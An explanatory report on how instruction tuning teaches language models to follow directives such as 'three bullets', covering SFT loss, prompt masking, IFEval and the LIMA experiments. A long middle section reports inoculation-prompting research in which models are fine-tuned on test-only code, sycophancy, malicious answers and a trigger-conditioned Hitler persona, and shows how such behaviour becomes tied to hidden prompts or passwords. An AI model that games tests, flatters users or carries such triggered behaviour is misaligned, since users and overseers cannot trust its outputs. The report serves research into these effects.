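# Instruction tuning: how language models learn that a directive such as "three bullets" specifies what to do

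## What is instruction tuning, and what does it mean to follow a directive?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on pairs of instructions and good responses. It is a large part of why a chatbot answers "Summarise this in three bullets" with a summary, usually in three bullets. It is less obvious whether the model learns from these pairs that "three bullets" sets a condition on this particular answer, or only that answers tend to look a certain way.

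### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. During this training, its developers adjusted the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The user's text is called the prompt, and the model's output is a continuation of it.

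A base model may continue a request without answering it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post of January 2022, gives an example from GPT-3, the company's best-known base model at the time. The prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old "in a few sentences". GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. One of them also ended with "in a few sentences", so the phrase affected the output, but only as wording to copy. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, attributed this to GPT-3's training, saying the model was guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. Requests on webpages often appear in lists, such as worksheets or sets of essay questions, so a base model may continue "Summarise this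 in three bullets" with "Now summarise it in one sentence".

A pretrained model may also produce a summary when prompted for one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a short program was for, and got an answer about half the time. Labellers also liked GPT-3's outputs much better when a few worked examples came before the request. OpenAI described its later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

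Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example responses, and training raises the probability of each response given its prompt. Instruction tuning is SFT on instruction–response pairs. In one pair from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), the instruction is "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by "The dog runs", and the response is "Le chien court". In a pair with a directive, the prompt might be a news article and the request "Summarise this in three bullets", and the response a three-bullet summary that a person or another model wrote.

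Before training, developers put each pair into a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and whose it is. The usual roles are system, user and assistant. The system message comes first and holds background instructions, often from the company that runs the product, and the user may never see it. The user message holds the request. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, the system message tells the model to always answer in the style of a pirate, and the user message asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template joins the two into one sequence of tokens and adds a marker that opens the assistant's message. The model continues from there until it generates the token that closes the message.

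An instruction-tuned model still continues text, but training has changed which continuation is likely after that opening marker. The documentation for PyTorch, a software library for training models, advises against using the chat template with the base version of Llama 3 because the extra special tokens are untrained in that version. In one exercise in the RLHF Book, the reader fine-tunes a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, and prints its answers to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops.

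Two other kinds of training often follow SFT. One, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course shows such a pair for the request "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". One response names Rayleigh scattering, and the other vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere and physics. Both are one sentence long, so the pair teaches the model about the quality of explanations but not about following the directive "in one sentence".

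Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example responses. The model generates outputs, a program scores them (by counting the bullets, say), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Kinds of directive, and a test for following them

A directive is the part of a prompt that specifies what the response must be like, and a constraint is the condition it sets. Most directives concern format (bullets, JSON, a title, capital letters), length (in words, sentences or paragraphs) or focus (what the answer should cover or leave out). A single request can mix these types. Ouyang and colleagues mention "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", which sets the number of items and limits the subject by decade and country.

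Cutting across these classes is the question of who can tell whether the output complies. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, call an instruction verifiable if a simple, deterministic program can check it. "Write 450 to 500 words" qualifies. "Write with a funny tone" does not, since nobody has laid down a standard for funny, and a person or another model has to judge. Every class has members of both sorts:

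| Class | A program can check it | It needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Exactly three bullet points" | "Lay it out so that it is easy to skim" |
| Length | "At most 50 words" | "Don't overexplain" |
| Focus | "Do not use the word *price*" | "Leave out anything about cost" |

The bottom row shows why directives about focus are hard to check. A program can check that an answer avoids the word "price", but the answer can still discuss only what things cost. The checkable directive is a rather poor substitute for the one the user cares about. For format and length, the check usually matches what the user wants more closely.

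Meeting a constraint once is weak evidence that a model has followed the directive. A model that learned in training to answer everything in bullets would comply with every request for bullets, but it would also use them if nobody asked. The test used from here on therefore keeps the question fixed, changes the directive, and checks whether the output changes in only the feature it specifies. For example, one can ask for a summary of the same article in three bullets, in five bullets, in one paragraph, and with no directive at all. The always-bullets model would fail this test when asked for a paragraph.

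Because models pick tokens with some randomness, the comparison needs rates and not single outputs. For a question *q*, a directive *d* and the constraint *c* that it states, the quantity of interest is

P(output meets *c* | *q* with *d*) − P(output meets *c* | *q* with another directive, or none).

For the always-bullets model and the constraint "uses bullets", both terms are 1 and the difference is 0. If a model gives exactly three bullets in 95 of 100 answers when the prompt asks for three, and in 90 of 100 when it asks for five, its compliance rate on "three bullets" is high, but the difference is only 0.05, so the directive has almost no effect.

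The words "in that respect alone" have to be read with some tolerance. Going from five bullets to three should not change the answer's language or introduce a factual error. But cutting an answer from 500 words to 50 has to remove some content, so somebody has to judge whether the content changed more than necessary. An answer can also pass without being good, since three bullets with false claims still meet a request for three bullets.

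### Where the method came from

Wei and colleagues at Google trained FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of labelling one. To test FLAN on a type of task, they left that whole cluster out of training. With no worked examples given to either model, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from these unseen types. A version trained without the instructions did substantially worse than FLAN.

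FLAN's instructions mostly named a task and specified little about how the answer should look. The closest they came to a directive in the modern sense was a suffix on classification tasks that listed the permitted answers. The benefit of instruction tuning also depended on model size. Among the models tested, it hurt performance on unseen tasks at 8 billion parameters and below.

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, was trained on prompts closer to what people type. Its SFT stage used 12,725 prompts, of which labellers wrote 11,295 and customers of OpenAI's service supplied the rest. There were fewer distinct instructions, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples. The team annotated 25.6% of these prompts as containing explicit constraints other than safety ones, so directives were a regular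 part of the data from the start.

The team also measured compliance directly, which was unusual. Contractors marked, yes or no, whether each output satisfied the constraint given in the instruction. The paper's example of a constraint is "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." InstructGPT's outputs satisfied these constraints more often than GPT-3's did.

Instruction tuning was only part of the training behind that result. A reinforcement learning stage followed SFT. Labellers ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The team then used an algorithm called PPO to adjust the SFT model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. The written comparison on constraints compares GPT-3 with models that had been through both stages, and it pools models of different sizes.

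When Ouyang and colleagues compare the training stages in their text, they use overall preference. Labellers liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt, then the SFT model, and liked the models after reinforcement learning best. Reinforcement learning added a large gain over SFT, and at 175 billion parameters labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. We can't tell from preference scores how much of the gain from either SFT or reinforcement learning came from following directives and how much came from answers that were better in other ways.

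The same ratings cast some doubt on FLAN's kind of data. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets, the model did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and worse than the team's own SFT model. The team suggested that FLAN's mix of tasks didn't match what their customers asked for, which was about 18% classification and question answering and about 57% open-ended writing and brainstorming.

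### IFEval, the standard check

Human ratings are slow and hard to reproduce, and a model used as a judge has its own faults. IFEval, published by Zhou and colleagues in November 2023, avoids both problems by using only verifiable constraints. It has 25 constraint templates, including "Your answer must contain exactly {N} bullet points", a ban on commas, a word that must appear N times, and a response all in lower case. Zhou and colleagues made the 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these constraints to an ordinary request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations (such as five paragraphs in under 20 words) and rephrase the rest, and checked every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a high score might mean only that a model can follow one particular wording.

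Strict scoring runs the checking program on the unmodified response, which fails some answers that a reader would accept. If the prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model sets the sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore checks the original response and seven variants, made by removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any of the eight versions passes. This produces some false passes, because an answer that exceeds a word limit may come in under it once the first line is removed.

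Strict and loose scoring both measure the share of individual constraints met and the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint. In late 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints under strict scoring and met every constraint for 76.9% of prompts. Under loose scoring, the figures were 85.4% and 79.3%.

Under the changed-directive test, some IFEval passes are much stronger evidence of following a directive than others. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, wants the name, location and year, and adds "Use less than 487 words." The sample response is a single line, and almost any answer to that question would pass with or without the directive. A response entirely in lower case is stronger evidence, because models hardly ever write that way unasked. IFEval doesn't also run its prompts without the directive, so it can't distinguish these cases.

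IFEval is now largely saturated and no longer separates strong models well, which was already apparent in 2024. In *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of nine language models, the strongest model of each family followed every instruction in 80–82% of prompts, and accuracy approached 100% in some categories, such as the language of the response. The *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPT-4o 83.7% under strict scoring and 88.4% under loose scoring, so some of the strict failures came from stray formatting and opening or closing lines. IFBench, a later test from the Allen Institute for AI, has 58 constraint types. Researchers still use IFEval to compare sets of training data, as in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), which averages the four scores into one and so hides the gap between strict and loose scoring.

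## How does training on pairs tie a directive to behaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example response. It doesn't check whether the response obeys its directive, so any link between the words "three bullets" and a three-bullet answer has to come from raising that probability alone. Whether a link forms depends largely on which responses the dataset pairs with which directives.

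### The loss, and why it skips the instruction

Write x for the prompt and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the example response. The loss on one pair is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the example, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the total, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Training computes the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter, and changes the parameters to reduce the total.

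The model predicts each response token from the prompt and the response tokens before it, so a directive can lower the loss wherever it helps to predict the next token. During training, those earlier response tokens come from the example rather than from the model's own output. Once the example has opened with a bullet, the model can predict later bullets from the first one. A directive that asks for bullets therefore improves prediction most at the start of the response.

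The sum covers only response tokens, although the prompt and response pass through the model as one sequence. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, multiplies the loss by 1 for the assistant's tokens and by 0 for the rest, which is called masking. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model is meant to write responses, so training it to predict users' questions wastes gradient signal and can lead it to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), on a family of Arabic-centred models, adds that masking avoids penalising short responses. Without masking, if the prompt were a long article and the response a single line, the article would supply nearly all of the loss.

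When the instruction is masked from the loss, the response tokens still depend on it, and the gradient from the response still reaches the parameters that process the words "three bullets". Leaving the instruction unmasked would also train the model to predict what users ask for, which is a different skill from answering in the form they asked for.

Some researchers think masking the prompt discards useful information. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on both the prompt and the response, leaving out only the template tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that zero weight on the prompt may leave a model struggling with unfamiliar prompts, while full weight on the response can make it overfit to common response patterns. It therefore gives each part its own adjustable weight. In a controlled comparison in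 *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. The difference is small, and results on maths problems provide little evidence about directives.

### What a directive is worth

An example invented for this report illustrates how much a model gains by using the directive. In 100 of a dataset's 1,000 pairs, the prompt asks for bullets and the response has them. In the other 900, the prompt doesn't mention bullets and the response has none. The example treats the choice between bullets and prose as one decision at the start of the response.

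A model that doesn't use the directive can at best learn the overall rate and give bullets a probability of 10% every time. Its loss is then −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats on each of the 100 bulleted responses and −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats on each of the other 900, an average of 0.325 nats per pair. A model that uses the directive can give the right opening a probability near 1 for every pair, which brings its average loss to about zero.

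Now suppose that all 1,000 responses have bullets, and the same 100 prompts ask for them. A model that always opens with a bullet pays nothing, so reading the directive gains nothing, and bullets become the default style. The 100 pairs with the directive are the same as before. Only the other 900 have changed. A dataset can also lie in between, with bullets in some responses to prompts that never asked for them:

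| Responses with bullets | Loss if the model ignores the directive | Loss if it reads the directive | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all on request | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 400, of which 100 on request | 0.673 | 0.573 | 0.100 |
| 1,000, of which 100 on request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All figures are in nats per pair. In the middle row, 300 unrequested bulleted answers cut the loss reduction available from using the directive by more than two-thirds, even though every request for bullets is still paired with a bulleted answer.

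The last column is the mutual information between the directive D and the form of the response B:

I(B; D) = H(B) − H(B | D).

H(B), the entropy of B, is the lowest average loss a model can reach without the directive, and H(B | D) is the lowest it can reach with it. In real data the question Q also carries information about B, so I(B; D | Q) measures the gain from adding the directive when the model already uses the question. If the directive to use bullets comes with every recipe question and no others, the model can predict bullets from the topic, and the gain is zero again. To prevent this, a dataset needs similar questions with different directives. Response tuning removes the instructions from the pairs, so the gain is zero for every directive.

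### Telling "three" from "bullets"

The same reasoning applies to the number. Suppose each of the 100 directives says "three bullets" and each response has three. A model that has learned to write three items whenever it sees the word "bullets" has the same loss on this data as one that has learned what "three" means. Only a prompt that asks for a different number, such as five, would show the difference.

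If the directives ask for two, three, four, five or six bullets equally often, ignoring the number adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to a model's loss on each bulleted response. The added loss occurs at the ends of bullets, where the next token either starts another bullet or closes the message. For a three-bullet response, continuing after the second bullet adds −ln(4/5) = 0.22 and stopping after the third adds −ln(1/4) = 1.39. The total is the same for every count. If the response opens with "Here are three points", nearly all of the added loss moves to the word "three".

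Averaged over a 120-token response, 1.61 nats is about 0.013 nats per token. This is small compared with the loss from predicting the answer's wording, so a developer watching the average loss would hardly notice whether the model had learned to follow the bullet count. The gradient is less diluted than the average suggests, because it is concentrated on the few tokens where the count matters. But even a strong signal on those tokens would not be enough, because the model also needs a way to track how many bullets it has written.

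These sums give the lowest loss a model could reach. They don't account for what the model learned before instruction tuning, and a pretrained model may already make bullets likely when the prompt asks for them.

### Asking for a trait during training

The experiments closest to this question come from work on how to stop a model from picking up an unwanted habit from its training responses. In inoculation prompting, researchers fine-tune a model on responses that all show some trait, using prompts with an added instruction that asks for that trait. They then test the model without the instruction. Two teams found out that they were testing the same idea, and published the method in October 2025 under the same main title.

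Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals when responding to general chat prompts. When every training example included the system message "You always speak in Spanish.", the tuned model, tested without that message, almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training message asked for capitals instead, the model tested without it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

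The team repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, with 2,000 examples. When the system message at test time was "You are a helpful assistant.", the model trained under the Spanish instruction gave English answers in capitals 35% of the time. Adding "Be concise." raised this to 75%. The model trained under the capitals instruction gave ordinary Spanish answers 100% of the time with the first message and 96% with the second. The two habits separated, but how cleanly depended on whether the system message included "Be concise.", which has nothing to do with Spanish or capitals.

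The mutual-information argument does not explain this result. All the training examples carry the same instruction, so within the dataset it gives no information about the response, and by that argument Spanish should become the default, as bullets did in the last row of the table. Spanish does not become the default because GPT-4.1 already answers in Spanish when told to. Spanish tokens therefore add little to the loss while the instruction is present, and training has little to correct. Capitals still add a lot to the loss. Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

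Researchers tested this explanation by creating a new association. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system message was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers under the Alice message, and it still answered in Spanish under the Bob message. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning caused German to spread to the Bob message too. The Alice message therefore prevented the spread only after the model had learned to associate it with German. A parallel test with capitals instead of German showed a weaker effect, so this doesn't work equally well for every trait.

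Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reached a similar conclusion using more practical cases. They fine-tuned models on code that passes only the visible test (Qwen 2 7B), restaurant ratings with a false link to ambiance (Llama 3 8B), agreement with a user's maths (Gemma 2B) and rude replies from Reddit (Qwen 2 7B). In all four cases, a well-chosen instruction in the training prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour at test time. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

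Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". That setting is disputed. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. The untrained Qwen 2 7B did not write test-only code under any of the instructions, yet some of them still worked, so what an instruction elicits before training can't be the whole explanation.

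One of Wichers and colleagues' smaller experiments used a directive on length. They had GPT-4.1 mini write playful and brief responses to about 1,700 requests, then fine-tuned the same model on them with "Write a brief response." added to each prompt. Asked afterwards for a response with no adjective, the model had kept nearly all the playfulness that ordinary training gives and almost none of the brevity. Their rough model of this is

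change in the trait without the instruction = k × (level in the training responses − level the untrained model shows with the instruction).

If the untrained model, when told to be brief, is already as brief as the examples, the bracketed term is zero and training doesn't shorten its unprompted answers. The factor k compares training's effect without the instruction to its effect with it. The team measured k for 32 combinations of training set, instruction and trait, and it was consistently close to 1. The method failed when they tried to teach empathy while inoculating against playfulness. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the instruction made both traits unsurprising and the model learned little of either.

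### Does the instruction become a trigger?

On a rival account, the model does learn the trait, but as something to do when that sentence is in the prompt. The instruction then works as a trigger, and the trait seems to vanish only because the test leaves the trigger out. The two accounts lead to different predictions for an irrelevant sentence, because any fixed sentence could work as a trigger, but a sentence has to be about Spanish to make Spanish unsurprising.

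Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and had a second model score how "evil" the results were, from 0 to 100. Ordinary training gave a score of about 92, while including instructions to give evil answers during training lowered it to about 32. Random sentences and neutral instructions left 97% and 95% of the trait in place, respectively. Instructions to show the trait also lowered the model's loss on the training responses, as the reduced-pressure account requires. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) formalises this account by defining the instruction's contribution as the difference in a response's log-probability with and without the instruction, which leaves less for training to attribute to the model's general behaviour.

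Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, got more mixed results from seven setups taken from the two original papers. When the training responses were both French and playful, irrelevant sentences suppressed some traits partly or fully. A fixed instruction to be playful also suppressed the French, which it didn't mention. When they replaced that instruction with thousands of rephrasings, most of the French came back. In most other setups, rephrasing also brought back the unwanted trait. On the Spanish-and-capitals data, though, irrelevant sentences made both traits spread more. Riché and Warncke conclude that part of the reported effect comes simply from changing the prompt between training and test, but say they can't tell how much. They ran only one training seed per data point, on weaker models than GPT-4.1.

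Grant and colleagues' own results are also consistent with the instruction acting as a trigger. One fixed instruction against sycophancy cut that trait from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, whereas drawing from three instructions cut it only to 41.1. If all three make the trait unsurprising, varying them shouldn't matter much. Varying them would, however, make it harder for the model to tie the trait to a particular sentence. Most of the "evil" that remained after inoculation also disappeared when the system message at test time differed from the one in training.

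Another way to test the accounts is to put the instruction back in the prompt. This needs a control, because an ordinary model also writes Spanish when told to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) recommends correcting for the prompt's effect on a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on code with security holes under the message "You are a malicious, evil assistant." and then tried harmless system messages such as "You are a truthful assistant." With several of these messages, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while two controls, the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code, did not.

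In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Hitler when a particular formatting instruction was present. Without inoculation, it gave that name in 31% of answers. The team then trained ten models with the inoculation message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them gave the name nearly every time when the message was present and almost never when it was absent.

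Putting the instruction back does not always fully restore the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut broad misbehaviour in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some of this protection remained even when the test prompt included the instruction. If the instruction acted only as a trigger, including it would have removed all of the protection.

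Both effects seem to be real, and the loss partly indicates when each dominates. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written under the inoculating instruction, and compared this with training on another model's answers. GPT-4.1's own answers were already likely under the instruction, so there was less to learn. With the instruction back in the prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were harmful after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. In further tests on two other models, the triggered behaviour increased as the training responses became less likely for the model being trained. The instruction seems to account for what the model can already do on request, and training seems to tie some of the rest to the instruction. However, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially and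 Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

The model often ties the behaviour to something other than the instruction's meaning. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the Hitler answers in some of Dubiński and colleagues' models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marks the bad examples with an invented word, negating the instruction often still elicited the behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts work as triggers. Prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one during training were more likely to bring the behaviour back. This kind of link would be useless for a directive, because a user who writes "no bullets" needs the opposite of what "bullets" produces. But if every training example carries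 the same positive instruction, the model can't learn from that data that "never" reverses it.

### Putting the contrast into the data

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added that missing contrast in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They used six setups, including one where French was the wanted trait and capitals the unwanted one. In each setup, 5% of the examples were clean, meaning they had only the wanted trait. The team paired these clean examples with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, including direct negations of the inoculating instruction, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. The other examples kept the instruction.

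The unwanted trait then appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, and the wanted trait survived better. The control makes this close to a direct test of the mutual-information argument, because it used the same examples, equally often and for the same amount of training, but put the inoculating instruction on all of them. The control did worse on both traits, so the gain came from how prompts were paired with responses.

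The unwanted trait leaked much more when the training data included responses that showed it under prompts that hadn't asked for it, like the 300 unrequested bulleted answers in the table. The opposite mistake, pairing clean responses with the inoculating instruction, did little harm. When the team replaced up to half of the responses under that instruction with clean ones, the trait's rate under the instruction fell roughly in step with its share of the examples. This also follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model's rates under each prompt match those in the data.

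The team's last variation comes closest to separating "three" from "bullets". They added a clause saying the instruction applied only when a certain password was present. Training examples with the right password showed the unwanted trait, while some examples without the trait had the same clause and a wrong password. After training, even the most effective of twelve wrong or altered passwords brought out much less of the trait than the right one. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which tested the method as a baseline, found that variants of the password could still recover the behaviour, so the models had not learned to require an exact match. A count is also harder to learn than a password, because all wrong passwords call for the same clean response, whereas "two", "three" and "four" each call for a different one.

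## Do models learn to read the directive, or only an answering style?

How much a model must learn from instruction–response pairs depends on what it learned in pretraining. If a base model already connects the words "three bullets" with three bullets, instruction tuning may only have to get the model to use that connection. Most experiments on this question were done between 2021 and 2024, with models that are now well out of date. Most also measured something broader than directives.

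### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known statement of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, which here means instruction tuning and any later training on preferences, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write forum posts, news reports and the answers of a helpful assistant, and on this view tuning picks out the assistant's answers. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

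To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit story-prompt forum, wrote another 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but responses in a uniform style. In many of the responses they wrote, they acknowledged the question before answering it.

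Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 pairs. The team itself read 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and that half of the 50 were excellent.

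So 1,000 examples can produce answers that people like. That is weak evidence that a model has learned to read directives, because an answer in a pleasant style can win a comparison without following any. In a side experiment on smaller models, the team had ChatGPT grade answers from 1 to 6. The description of the top grade mentioned "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", so a model could raise its score by putting every answer in bullets.

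LIMA's training prompts also gave the model little reason to look for a requested form. The wikiHow prompts were just titles, such as "How to cook an omelette?", and the responses were the articles, which averaged 1,811 tokens. The team dropped Stack Exchange answers under 1,200 characters or over 4,096. Response length therefore depended on the source, and hardly ever on a request in the prompt. By the mutual-information argument, pairs like these teach a default style.

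### Six examples with a required structure

Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem in preliminary experiments, which they describe in Appendix E. LIMA answered many questions well but was unreliable when the prompt specified a structure, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with several given elements. They therefore added six training examples with format constraints, including requests for a product page with the sections Highlights, About the Product and How to Use, and for question–answer pairs based on an article. They then tried "a few questions" with format constraints and reported that the responses greatly improved.

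The appendix prints two of these comparisons. One prompt asks for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named elements, from goals and objectives to a timeline and budget. Without the six examples, LIMA wrote an executive summary for an invented café and listed parts of its own choosing. With them, it wrote five sections under the requested headings, in the requested order, though its fine-tuning data contained no marketing plans. The other prompt asks for a news article in bullet points. LIMA produced bullets with the six examples and more paragraphs of news prose without them.

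The marketing plan is better evidence that the model reads the directive, because the prompt lists the headings and a general habit of using headings wouldn't produce that particular set. A general habit could produce the bullets, and the team lists bulleted summaries among the tasks with related training examples. Neither prompt sets a length or a number of bullets.

This was a small, qualitative check. The appendix gives no success rate, and there is no control with six ordinary examples added. The size of the original training set is also unclear, because a footnote describes removing examples of a task while the appendix describes adding them. The comparison could be 994 examples against 1,000, or 1,000 against 1,006.

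The result supports the hypothesis because six examples can hardly teach a model what a heading or a bullet is. LLaMA must have learned that in pretraining, along with much of what it takes to arrange a text under given headings. But the result also limits the hypothesis. If tuning only had to select the assistant's way of writing, about a thousand good answers in a uniform style should have been enough, but the model trained on those alone did not show this ability reliably.

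Both readings seem right, but they concern different claims. Appendix E favours the claim that the capability comes from pretraining, but it counts against the assumption that a model which has learned an assistant's style will also follow directives on form. The six examples seem to have led the model to let the form of its answer depend on the prompt.

A better-documented experiment in the same paper shows a similar effect from adding a few examples of a missing kind. LIMA's original thousand training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the team talked to it. After they added 30 example dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46.

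### Taking the instruction out of training

Another way to find out what a model learns from instructions is to remove them and see what gets worse. Wei and colleagues had done this with two versions of FLAN. One was trained on bare inputs and outputs, and the other with the name of the task and dataset in place of the instruction. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen types of task, so the wording of the instructions was useful. But FLAN's instructions mostly required the model to recognise a task from its description, and learning to do that is different from learning to meet a condition on the answer.

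Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed less and got a different result. They used 756 language tasks for training and 119 unseen ones for testing, each with a written definition. They fine-tuned Google's 770-million-parameter T5 model separately with the original definitions, with simplified ones and with none. The simplified definitions listed only the permitted labels for classification tasks and were empty for most other tasks. Models trained with simplified definitions scored almost as well on unseen tasks as models trained with the originals.

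Kung and Peng then asked where the improvement over plain T5 came from. Before tuning, 27% of T5's answers to classification tasks were among the permitted labels. Training on a single instance of each task raised this to 97%, and the share of correct answers rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking one of the permitted labels at random was correct 42.6% of the time, so with this little training the tuned model did no better than chance. With 200 instances per task, 52% of its answers were correct.

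Kung and Peng concluded that instruction tuning may largely teach "superficial patterns, such as the output space and format". That is a fair worry about whether the model understands the task, which was their question, but it seems less of a worry about whether the model follows directives on format. The test tasks were unseen, and a fixed answering style can't produce the right labels for tasks whose labels differ. A model that stays within the permitted labels 97% of the time must be getting some information about the answer's form from the prompt.

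It is less clear which parts of the prompt the model uses. In the experiments on definitions, the prompt also contained two worked examples, and the model could copy the form of the answer from those. The examples also help explain why simplifying the definitions hurt performance so little, since a written definition adds little once two examples have shown the task.

The same paper tested T0, another model based on T5, which was better at the tasks than Kung and Peng's own tuned model but worse at giving its answers in the required form. T0 kept to the permitted labels only 65% of the time and got 34% of classification answers right, below the random guesser. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to the permitted labels, T0 got 51% right and their own model got 47%.

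Their last experiment used Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on 52,000 instructions. Without training on the task collection, Alpaca scored 44.4 on generative tasks with the full definitions and 34.8 with the simplified ones, measured by overlap in wording with a reference answer. On classification tasks, simplifying the definitions lowered the score by only 3.4 points. Alpaca evidently used the definitions when the form of the answer didn't reveal the task. Its training data had thousands of different instructions, whereas T5 was trained on one definition for each task.

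### Asking for the wrong task

A model that reads its prompt should do worse on a task if the prompt describes a different one. Webson and Pavlick tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021) using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for combining the two sentences. Some contained the proper question ("Are we justified in saying that…?"), some contained a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news, and some contained an irrelevant sentence about cooking stock.

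One study trained each model on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, all written in the same prompt template. Models learned just as fast when the template was irrelevant to the task as when it was a proper one. This is weak evidence about whether models read the directive, because the template never varied during training and the labels were enough to teach the task.

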